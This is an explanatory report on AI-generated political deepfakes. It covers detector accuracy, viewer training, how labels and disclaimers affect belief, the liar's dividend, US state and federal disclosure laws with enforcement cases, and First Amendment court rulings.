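A detector is a program that scores a video on how likely it is to be AI-generated. Researchers often report its accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test made specifically for political video, with 10,800 generated clips and 2,632 real ones. Eight freely downloadable models each made one clip from each of the same 1,350 descriptions of speeches, debates, protests and other civic scenes. The politicians, parties and countries in the descriptions are invented, so other researchers can use the clips without spreading deepfakes of real people. The real clips show protests and official events, and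 the official footage comes from US government bodies and the Kremlin.

On CivicBench, six existing detectors had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781, where 0.5 is chance. They did much better on a general collection of AI video that included clips from the models used in their training. STREAM's AUC, for example, was 0.985 on that collection and 0.714 on CivicBench.

A detector learns the traces that particular video models leave, and a new model may leave different ones. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single newer model. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial models they tested but stayed at about 0.70 on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Training the same detector on clips from a different model lowered its average AUC slightly. Detectors therefore need frequent updates, and their makers can't be sure an update will help with the next model.

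Cakiroglu and colleagues also built their own detector, Tau-Anchor, which reached an AUC of 0.941 on CivicBench. It scored only 0.715 on a set of official statements and matching fakes from DF26, where no existing detector exceeded 0.462. The DF26 result is a better guide to how Tau-Anchor would perform on unfamiliar political video.

Compression could also hurt accuracy, because platforms shrink uploaded videos and may erase faint traces. The CivicBench researchers tested this by reducing the size of 924 real clips and compressing them once more. No detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05, far less than the loss from unfamiliar models. The test didn't cover fakes that are compressed again each time people share them from app to app. Deliberate changes to a file can reduce accuracy much more, by making detectors miss a fake or flag real footage as fake.

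False alarms are a serious problem even without tampering. A detector's makers choose a threshold score above which it flags a video. Cakiroglu and colleagues set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of real clips, but the existing detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real political footage.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high when most videos are real. The table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical set of 10,000 political clips, 500 of them AI-generated, with both detectors adjusted to flag exactly 5% of real clips.

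| Who or what judges the clips | Fakes flagged (of 500) | Real clips flagged (of 9,500) | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers, at the rates in DF26 | 263 | 2,280 | 10% |
| The existing detector with the highest AUC on CivicBench | 182 | 475 | 28% |
| Tau-Anchor on CivicBench | 390 | 475 | 45% |

The rates for viewers and software come from different clips, so the table doesn't show which is better. In all three cases, though, most of the flagged clips are real, so a platform that automatically labelled everything its detector flagged would mostly label real footage.

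People and detection software may work better together than either does alone, because they seem to detect different things. The LTX clips that viewers couldn't distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, which had AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84 on them.

### Does training help?

Short lessons can help people recognise AI-generated images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five lessons on 1,200 Americans, randomly assigning each person one lesson or none. The first lesson listed common flaws, such as inconsistent lighting, and the second added example pictures. The third was a game in which people hunted for flaws. In the fourth, people judged images and learned after each round whether they were right. The fifth explained how AI makes images. Everyone then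 judged a mix of real and fake images, and the researchers invited them back two weeks later to judge a different set.

The lessons improved people's ability to recognise fakes by up to 13 percentage points, and people continued to trust real images. That continued trust matters because most of what people see is real, and some earlier training had made them suspicious of everything.

The 13 points come from the most effective of five lessons, and the test used still images. People can study a picture for as long as they like, but a flaw in a video may last half a second. Lessons about particular flaws also go out of date. Someone who has learned to look for misshapen hands may become more confident that a fake is real once video models draw hands correctly.

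Brief media literacy warnings are much less effective than lessons. Petrova reports that the warnings had almost no measurable effect in the week-long experiment with deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma.

### What a label does to belief

A sponsor's disclaimer or a platform's label can correct the belief that an event happened. It doesn't necessarily repair the politician's reputation, and it may also affect the sponsor's.

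The evidence on how labels affect belief is fairly strong. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw no label, while others saw one of several labels in a small banner under the image.

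Every label reduced belief, by an amount that depended on its wording. In the first experiment, labelling the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, while labelling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and included a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

This makes sense because "AI-generated" describes how someone made an image, while "manipulated" suggests that someone is trying to fool the viewer. "Manipulated" is a fair label for a misleading image, but not for Bruce Blakeman's Tooth Fairy, who is AI-generated and fools nobody. All the images in these experiments were misleading, so the results don't show how labels change the effect of obvious satire.

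The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. A person who shares a video because it is funny, or because it makes an opponent look bad, may not care that it is fake. The label could therefore make viewers less likely to believe a video without reducing how many people see it.

### Deepfakes that influence people who know they are fake

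Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a warning cancels a deepfake's effect on people's judgement. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second video that looked secretly filmed in a bar. In it, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read that the platform had flagged this particular video as a deepfake. A control group instead saw a real recording of an actor in which the noise of a slot machine covered the confession.

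Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 people, also included a real version of the confession and a general warning that deepfakes exist. These were the average ratings:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
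| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| None, with noise over the confession | | −0.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control group. The specific warning reduced this effect by 1.52 points, or about 63%. The video kept the other 37% of its effect, even though participants had good reason to ignore it. These percentages are rough, since each group had only 34 to 48 people.

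Many participants relied on the video even though they had been warned and agreed it was fake, so disbelief in the warning can't explain the whole result. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with the warning agreed that it was fake. Of those 52, 28 still used the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. The third experiment, with 223 British participants, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to having eaten meat. Of the 30 people who had read the warning and thought the video was fake, half still relied on the video.

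A less worrying possible explanation is that some participants treated the confession as part of the plot, as people watching a film accept that a character is a thief. Carter is fictional, and the video was nearly all they knew about him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The effect could be smaller with a well-known senator.

Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on a much larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which included two experiments with 1,250 British adults each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness names a fictional local politician as the driver. Those who read a warning thought the politician less guilty than those who watched without one, but still guiltier than those who saw no video.

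In the second experiment, a narrator told some participants that the witness had several fraud convictions. This information also made the politician seem less guilty, but even combined with the warning, it removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. A platform label would probably discredit a video less than that combination did.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. The account of the accident didn't say who was driving, so anyone who rejected the witness's accusation had no one else to blame. If this is right, a reply that explains what really happened should work better than a notice that only calls a video fake. For example, after the false report that Catherine Connolly had left the Irish presidential race, new footage of her campaigning would have given voters a true story to replace the false one.

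### When a label changes nothing

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studied written arguments rather than fabricated events. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*).

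The messages moved support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Over 90% of the people who received a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. However, "expert AI model" is a more flattering description of the author than most labels give, and a plain "AI-generated" label might have made the messages less persuasive.

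The contrast with the Carter video is reasonable, because an argument for paying college athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, so learning that AI wrote it gives readers little reason to change their minds. A video of a bribe confession matters only as evidence, and a warning undermines its value as evidence. Labels should therefore help most with realistic fabrications and do little to political videos that persuade by argument, such as one in which an AI-generated narrator criticises a senator's real voting record.

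### The cost to the sponsor

Disclaimers can hurt the politician who uses AI without helping the one under attack. Scott Babwah Brennen and his team at New York University showed people ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Each ad carried the disclaimer required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or none. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that the study had about 1,000 participants.

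Brennen explained the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). When an attack ad had no disclaimer, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. A disclaimer lowered the attacker's rating and left the target's unchanged. Brennen said his team had not predicted this.

The disclaimer's effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice it. They appeared when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or had no stated party. Viewers already thought poorly of the other party's candidates, so their opinion couldn't fall much further. A campaign may still care about a small loss of trust among its supporters, because it depends on them for donations and turnout.

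The wording also affected how viewers thought the video was made. Michigan's disclaimer calls the video "manipulated" and says it shows speech or conduct that did not occur, but doesn't mention AI. Florida's mentions generative AI but not manipulation. People who saw Michigan's disclaimer mostly guessed that the makers had used ordinary video editing. The most informative disclaimer would therefore say both that the scene didn't happen and that AI made it.

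An AI disclaimer reduces trust in an advertisement even if the advertisement was made without AI. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, both with the same script. In one version, AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, whether or not it was true, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

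Consultants make these advertisements and would benefit from looser rules, so their foundation had an interest in finding that labels reduce trust in a campaign. Its result nevertheless agrees with that of the New York University team, which had no such interest. Campaigns can avoid this loss of trust by hiding their use of AI, unless somebody finds out. This may help explain why most of the advertisements on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had no AI disclaimer.

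### Faint, spoken and full-length notices

A label can only affect viewers who notice it. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments said they missed the banner at first, even though they were looking at a single post. In the consultants' study, many viewers overlooked the disclaimer when it was in small type, while large type lowered trust. Platform labels can also be easy to miss. *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections, We're Still Working*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes one as "a small, gray line". Brennen told Michigan Public in 2026 that he wasn't sure laws aimed specifically at AI were making much difference.

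The warnings in the deepfake experiments were much harder to miss. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' research had to look at a separate warning for at least five seconds before the video began. Suppose such a warning removes 63% of a deepfake's effect, as in the Carter experiment, and a faint corner notice works equally well on anyone who reads it. If a quarter of viewers read the corner notice, it would remove about 16% of the total effect. A large notice that 80% of viewers read would remove about 50%.

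A spoken disclaimer reaches people who aren't looking closely at the screen, but not those who watch without sound or scroll away before it plays. Bridge Michigan described a June 2026 advertisement by Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, that shows him driving a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen. At the end, an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, says Michigan law requires her to disclose that AI made the whole video. The disclosure is complete and unusually clear, but it comes too late for some viewers and attributes words to another real politician that she didn't say.

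A notice that stays on screen throughout a video is still there if someone reposts a short extract. A statement outside the video is easy to lose, as happened when Elon Musk shared the Harris parody without its title. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes a similar case in Sudan in March 2024, when a member of the public made a fake recording of a paramilitary leader plotting with civilian politicians. People knew at first that it was AI-generated, but others later shared it as authentic, and national television helped to spread it.

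None of these studies compared a corner notice, a spoken disclaimer and a notice shown throughout on the same political video. A large notice that stays on screen for the whole video is probably best for correcting beliefs, but sponsors have good reason to choose the least noticeable one the law allows.

### What people assume about unlabelled video

If people get used to seeing labels on AI-generated videos, they may assume that unlabelled videos are real. Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity", but they couldn't test it because each participant saw only one post.

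Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and a platform labels 40 of them. The other 960 clips include 60 fakes, so the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake falls from 10% to about 6%. Viewers are right to trust unlabelled clips slightly more than before. But if they assume the platform has checked every clip, they will believe all 60 remaining fakes, and the makers of those fakes will be better off than if the platform had labelled nothing.

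Viewers can currently infer little about whether an American campaign ad is AI-generated from the absence of an AI disclaimer, because most known AI-generated campaign ads lack one. Deliberate hoaxes are even less likely to carry a disclaimer, because it would reveal the deception.

Warnings can also make people distrust real material. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 even when the confession was real. Yet people who read the reminder were no more likely to call either video a deepfake. The reminder seems to have made them less sure of what they had seen without helping them recognise a fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such general warnings.

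### The liar's dividend

Politicians with something to hide benefit when people doubt real footage. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. The more convincing fakes people have seen, the more believable a politician's claim that a real recording is fake. In 2025, for example, Donald Trump said that a video showing items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his staff had indicated it was real.

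Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and said it was hard to know what was true. Others read one in which the politician accused opponents of making the story up. The rest saw an apology or no response.

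Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, including among people outside the politician's party. They worked better than apologising or staying silent, but mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

The exception for video is less reassuring now because the researchers ran their experiments before realistic AI video was widely available. At that time, a politician who called a clear recording fake was asking people to believe in a kind of fake most of them had never seen. By 2026, many voters had watched convincing deepfakes of politicians in campaign advertisements. Repeating the experiments would show whether denying video evidence has become more effective.

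Clark and Lewandowsky's results give some idea of how much a false denial might achieve. When they wrongly told people that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, his guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29, but 66% of them still judged him guilty because of the video. The same false warning about the influencer's real confession had no significant effect. The tendency to believe a video despite a warning therefore applies to real footage as well as fakes. The warnings appeared to come from a social media platform, and people may be less willing to believe a denial from an accused politician.

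### How people judged two recordings in Sudan

Mohamed studied how people reacted to two disputed audio recordings on X during the civil war that began in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. One recording was a deepfake and the other was real.

In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted a deepfake in which the leader of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seems to discuss an attack on civilians. Mohamed classified 106 of the most popular comments. About 82% rejected the post and 9% accepted it, but only 10% of the reasons that sceptical commenters gave concerned AI. Distrust of the presenter accounted for 37% of the reasons, and support for al-Burhan or the army for another 15%. Some people thought the recording was genuine and defended what he said in it.

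These commenters correctly judged the recording to be fake, but largely for reasons that would have led them to reject a real one too. An army supporter who dismisses every accusation from a hostile source will reject real evidence against al-Burhan along with deepfakes of him.

In the second recording, the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed views about the 2018 revolution that angered many people. Ardol said in July 2023 that AI had produced the recording, but investigations found that it was authentic. Of 105 popular comments, about 91% rejected his statement and 2% accepted it, so his attempt to benefit from the liar's dividend failed, at least among these commenters.

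Politics mattered here too, since many people mentioned Ardol's reputation or demanded that he take responsibility. But the most common reason, at 35%, was that people didn't believe AI could have made the recording. They pointed to overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes. These are sensible arguments about the content and the technology, so the case only partly supports Mohamed's conclusion that people mainly judge by source and political belief.

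Popular comments on X are also a poor sample of the Sudanese public, because people choose whether to comment and other users decide which comments become popular. Mohamed's categories combined reactions to the recordings with reactions to the posts around them, so a comment could count as distrustful even if its writer thought the recording was real.

The commenters' best argument against Ardol was that AI could not produce three people talking over one another in local slang. That was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. A politician who claims today that a recording is AI-generated is harder to refute by listening alone, so journalists may need the original file or a witness who was in the room.

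## What do the rules in the United States require?

Most American rules on AI-generated political ads require a disclaimer but don't ban the ads. Nearly all of them are state laws, because no federal statute specifically addresses AI in campaign advertising. The same video can therefore be legal without a disclaimer in Georgia, need one in Oregon and be illegal in Minnesota.

### Federal law

The closest thing to a federal rule on political deepfakes is an older ban on impersonating a campaign. Federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and nobody may pose as a campaign to raise money. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to clarify that the ban covers deceptive deepfakes. The commission received more than 2,000 comments, according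 to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), and decided in September 2024 to issue an interpretive rule instead of new regulations. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) explains that the ban applies whatever the technology, from forged signatures to AI.

That rule is nonbinding guidance, and the ban itself applies only when someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate. A rival who posts a damaging deepfake of a senator from a fake account in the senator's name probably breaks the law. If he runs the same deepfake as an advertisement under his own name, he can answer that he never claimed to speak for the senator. The ban is even less likely to apply to independent outside groups, because the part that isn't about fundraising covers only candidates and their agents.

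In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, voted 3–2 to propose that radio and television stations ask political advertisers whether they had used AI. If they had, the station would announce it on air and record it in its public files, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal would have required a notice for any AI-generated content, even Bruce Blakeman's Tooth Fairy, but it did not cover online video. Carr (2024) attacked it in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* as a last-minute change that echoed a Democratic Party initiative. Carr now chairs the FCC, and the proposal has not become a rule.

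Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by October 2026. The bipartisan Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about candidates. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) shows that the Senate version went to committee in March 2025 and lists no amendments since. In June 2026, Senator Jeff Merkley and four colleagues introduced a bill against false AI-generated election media that also deals with voter rolls.

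The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July 2026, would amend the ban on impersonating a campaign. According to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, the ban would explicitly cover AI-generated content, apply to everyone, and no longer require that the impersonation be damaging. Outside groups would lose their exemption. But the summary still describes people who purport to act on a campaign's behalf, so a super PAC that puts its own name on a deepfake might have the same defence as before. Supporters who present the bill as a ban on showing candidates "doing or saying something they never did" may be overstating its reach.

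In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order isn't specifically about elections. As of August 2026, two state election laws were known to be out of force, both because of free-speech challenges, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

### Why stations must air some deepfakes

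Under section 315 of the Communications Act, broadcasters and local cable companies may not edit a legally qualified candidate's advertisement or reject it because of its content, even if it contains a deepfake. Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* describes the exceptions as extreme, chiefly an advertisement that would violate a federal criminal law. The rule prevents a station from favouring one candidate by censoring another. Because stations can't edit or reject these advertisements for their content, the Supreme Court has held that they aren't liable for it.

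Outside groups have no such right to airtime. A station may refuse their advertisements, and if it airs a false one, the target can sue the station for defamation. Candidates' lawyers therefore send stations warning letters. When Senator Jon Ossoff said the advertisement showing him getting beauty treatments should come down, stations were free to drop it because its sponsor was a super PAC. Stations would have had to air the same advertisement if his opponent's campaign had bought it.

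State deepfake laws probably don't override the federal rule on candidates' advertisements. The rule's main exception is for federal crimes, so a Texas station would presumably still have to air a candidate's deepfake during the 30 days when state law makes some deepfakes a crime. Most states with deepfake laws exempt stations in this position, according to Broadcast Law Blog. The federal rule doesn't apply to cable networks or websites, which may refuse advertisements from both candidates and outside groups.

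### How many states have laws?

In August 2026 Axios, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and that courts had permanently blocked those of California and Hawaii. In October Solender cited the same organisation for a total of 31 states, of which four prohibited certain uses and 27 required disclosure. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the October total includes the two blocked laws. If so, 31 states had passed such laws but only 29 could enforce them.

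The number of states with bans, as opposed to disclosure laws, is less certain than the total. Axios named three states with bans in effect: Minnesota and Texas, where they apply for a period before each election, and Maryland, where the ban applies all year. JD Supra's *AI in Political Advertising* also lists Alabama and Mississippi among states with broad prohibitions, while *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, uses Mississippi as an example of a disclaimer law. The sources may disagree because a law that bans deepfakes unless they carry a notice fits both descriptions.

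### What varies between the states

Some laws cover anyone who distributes a political deepfake, while others apply only if the sponsor means to harm a candidate. FiftyPlusOne points out that requiring intent to harm makes enforcement difficult. This requirement also excludes flattering videos, such as one that turns the sponsor's own candidate into a superhero.

**What counts as deceptive.** Many laws judge content by how a reasonable person would react to it. Others consider the maker's state of mind. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that some of these require proof of intent to deceive, while others penalise distributors who should have known that the content was fabricated.

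Many laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. JD Supra lists Florida, Indiana, Michigan, New York, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin among the states whose disclaimer rules apply at any time. A short period restricts less speech and covers the weeks when a hoax is hardest to correct, but it doesn't cover earlier material, such as the series Citizens for Sanity ran in June.

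**The disclaimer.** Vermont prescribes the wording of the disclaimer, which begins "This media has been manipulated or generated by digital technology". Colorado and Utah also require details such as who made the deepfake, when, and how they edited it. Colorado and Washington require a label in the file's metadata. A sponsor who runs one advertisement in several states may need a different disclaimer for each. Broadcast Law Blog notes that in a few states, the criminal and civil laws are inconsistent about what the disclaimer must contain.

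Most states exempt satire and parody. Courts blocked the California and Hawaii laws partly over their treatment of satire, so legislators elsewhere have a strong reason to keep the exemption.

In most of these states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have it taken down, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison sentences for felonies. In a few states, including Montana and Virginia, a candidate could also sue over an unauthorised AI imitation under the right to control their own likeness, much as a company sues over its trademark.

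### Three laws compared

The laws of Texas, Oregon and New York show how much the wording matters:

| | Texas (2019) | Oregon (2024) | New York (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes certain deepfakes a crime | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Covers | Video | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
| Main test | The maker intended to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | A reasonable person would believe it | It looks or sounds convincing, and the distributor knows it is deceptive |
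| Period | Last 30 days | Any time | Any time |
| Satire | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Criminal prosecution, with up to a year in jail | Court action by the state, with a penalty of up to $10,000 | The State Board of Elections takes complaints |

The Texas ban is severe but easy to avoid. The text that National Law Review reproduces covers someone who "creates" a deepfake video and causes its publication within 30 days of an election. It doesn't cover a person who only shares the video, and a campaign that hired a studio could argue that the studio created it. The law also wouldn't cover a fake phone call like the one in New Hampshire, because it has no video. James Talarico tried to close two of these gaps as a state legislator, before he became a target himself. His bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, proposed to drop the 30-day limit and to cover anyone who "causes to be created"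 a deepfake.

Oregon's law is broader but milder. It covers messages for or against a candidate or ballot measure, however little the sponsor spends. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) requires a notice that the image or recording has been manipulated, but sets no minimum size or duration for the notice. The wording also suits altered footage better than wholly generated video. To count as synthetic media, a video must leave a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version", and a wholly generated scene has no original. A defendant could raise this point, though a court might well interpret the phrase broadly.

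New York's duty applies to people, companies, campaigns and committees that distribute deceptive media and have "actual knowledge" that it is deceptive. This condition protects a voter who shares a deepfake in good faith, but it also makes cases harder to prove against anyone who didn't make it. A bill in the New York State Legislature would remove the knowledge condition and ban distributing such media outright.

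### One parody in six states

Suppose a 60-second parody appears on social media 45 days before an election for governor. In it, a lifelike version of one candidate sits in a realistic television studio and promises to replace the state's teachers with slot machines. The label "AI-generated" appears in small grey letters in a bottom corner.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee's 85-second deepfake of Talarico reading his old posts carried a faint notice in the corner for most of its length. Hany Farid told Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, that he missed the notice when he first looked. The committee also had the fake Talarico praise the posts with remarks such as "oh, I love this one too", though there is no evidence he ever said these things. It released the video in March, far outside the 30 days covered by the Texas ban.

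| State | Does the law apply 45 days before? | Likely answer for the parody |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | No | Legal when posted. Publishing it again in the last 30 days could be a crime, if a prosecutor can prove intent to deceive |
| Oregon | Yes | Probably legal, because satire is exempt |
| New York | Yes | Probably legal, if officials accept that it is parody |
| Vermont | Yes, from 90 days before | If it counts as deceptive, the notice is inadequate because it lacks the prescribed sentence |
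| Minnesota | Only if that day falls within the state's pre-election period | Possibly illegal, since a notice is no defence |
| Georgia | The state doesn't require disclosure | Legal, unless it is defamatory |

In Oregon and New York, the outcome depends mostly on the absurdity of the slot machine promise. If the candidate instead promised to close 40 rural schools, viewers might believe it, and the sponsor could hardly call it satire. Oregon would then require a notice. The small print might be enough there, although a prosecutor could argue that "AI-generated" doesn't tell viewers that the video is manipulated. A state that requires a clear and easily visible notice might not accept it.

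The video's sponsor matters most on television. A station would have to air it for the rival candidate but could refuse it from a super PAC. Online, an unpaid supporter could post it without reporting any spending, but New York law would still require the supporter to include a notice for viewers if the video were deceptive and not parody. A campaign that knowingly reposted it would probably have to include one too. The federal ban on impersonating a campaign wouldn't apply, because it protects only federal candidates and parties. In a U.S. Senate race, the ban would probably add little restriction as long as the sponsor used its own name.

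### Enforcement so far

Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, a candidate in a Republican primary for Congress, posted AI-generated videos of Representative Janelle Bynum, a Democrat, and Governor Tina Kotek. In one, Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, which had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July, Kotek has glowing red eyes and Bynum has claws as they terrify children in what looks like a Satanic ritual.

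Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, complained on May 15 that the videos had no AI disclaimer, and the state opened an investigation. Lockwood called the complaint "frivolous" and the law unconstitutional, and noted that it exempts satire (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). He has the better argument about the ritual, since no reasonable person would believe it took place. The state also has a financial reason to be careful, because the law makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

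The process was too slow to affect the primary, which Lockwood lost that month. In July investigators still hadn't decided whether to take him to court. Oregon's law also covers flattering material, and they were examining whether a candidate for a county commission had used AI-generated images of herself.

A complaint in October may be a better test, because it concerns an image that is much easier to mistake for reality than a woman with claws. A committee called Don't Rank Julia, which opposed Julia Brim-Edwards' campaign to lead Multnomah County, posted a picture of her without a disclaimer. It resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview, but her skin was greyer and her expression grim. Bobbie Regan, a donor to Brim-Edwards who filed the complaint, said the image made the candidate look 15 to 20 years older.

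*Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (OPB, 2026) reports that a major donor to the committee said the designer had used Photoshop, not AI. OPB found the words "made with Google AI" in the file's metadata. Whether the designer used AI may not matter, because Oregon's law also covers "similar digital technology". The committee took the picture off its website after OPB asked about it, but it was still on Instagram the next day.

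In New York, Jay Jacobs, the chair of the state Democratic committee, filed a complaint on August 10 over Bruce Blakeman's videos of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Newsday had identified at least 17 videos by Blakeman that seemed to contain AI-generated material. Many had a disclosure at the end, but some had none. Jacobs also objected that Blakeman was paying for the videos with public matching funds (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). Blakeman's campaign had already called the videos satire. The defence is strong for videos that turn Hochul and Mamdani into *South Park* characters, but weaker for lifelike scenes. The board declined to comment.

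Candidates can also threaten to sue under ordinary defamation law, which applies whether or not a state has a deepfake law. Epperson (2026) reported in *Cooke calls Van Orden’s AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* that Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, threatened to sue for defamation in October over videos that Representative Derrick Van Orden had posted using her image and voice.

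None of these complaints is known to have led to a fine or a conviction. Even Oregon's maximum penalty of $10,000 would be a small expense for a large sponsor. It is less than 2% of the average spending behind the AI-generated advertisements on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list. The best-known penalty for an election deepfake came under a different kind of law. In 2024 the FCC fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million for breaking rules on falsified caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following year.

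## Why have courts struck down some deepfake laws and let others stand?

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, mostly because the laws restricted more political speech than the states could justify. Minnesota's ban is still in force only because its challengers waited too long or couldn't show that it threatened them. No court in these cases has decided that a ban on political deepfakes is constitutional.

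| Law | Latest known ruling | Is it unconstitutional? | Can officials enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, on people who share deepfakes | August 29, 2025 | Yes | Not against the three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655, on platforms | August 5, 2025 | Not decided, but it conflicts with a federal statute | Not against two platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191 | January 30, 2026 | Yes | No |
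| Minnesota's ban | February 9, 2026 | Not decided | Yes |
| Montana SB 25 | September 16, 2026 | Probably, in a preliminary ruling | Not against the two plaintiffs |

### How the First Amendment applies to fake videos

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and protects political speech most strongly. Judges apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its topic or message. The state must prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive measure would work, and few laws pass. A ban on deepfakes of candidates faces this test because it depends on what the video shows, while a ban on loudspeakers after midnight faces an easier one because it applies whatever the speaker is saying.

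The First Amendment also protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as Alvarez had done. Governments can still punish lies in a few long-established categories, such as fraud and defamation, but these cases usually require proof of actual harm.

Parody of public figures has strong protection too. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a mock advertisement in which he recalls having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print called it a parody. A jury awarded him damages for emotional distress, although it found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as fact. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, ruling that a public figure can win such a case only if the parody contains a false statement of fact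 and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The advertisement didn't look like a recording of Falwell, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a parody looks real.

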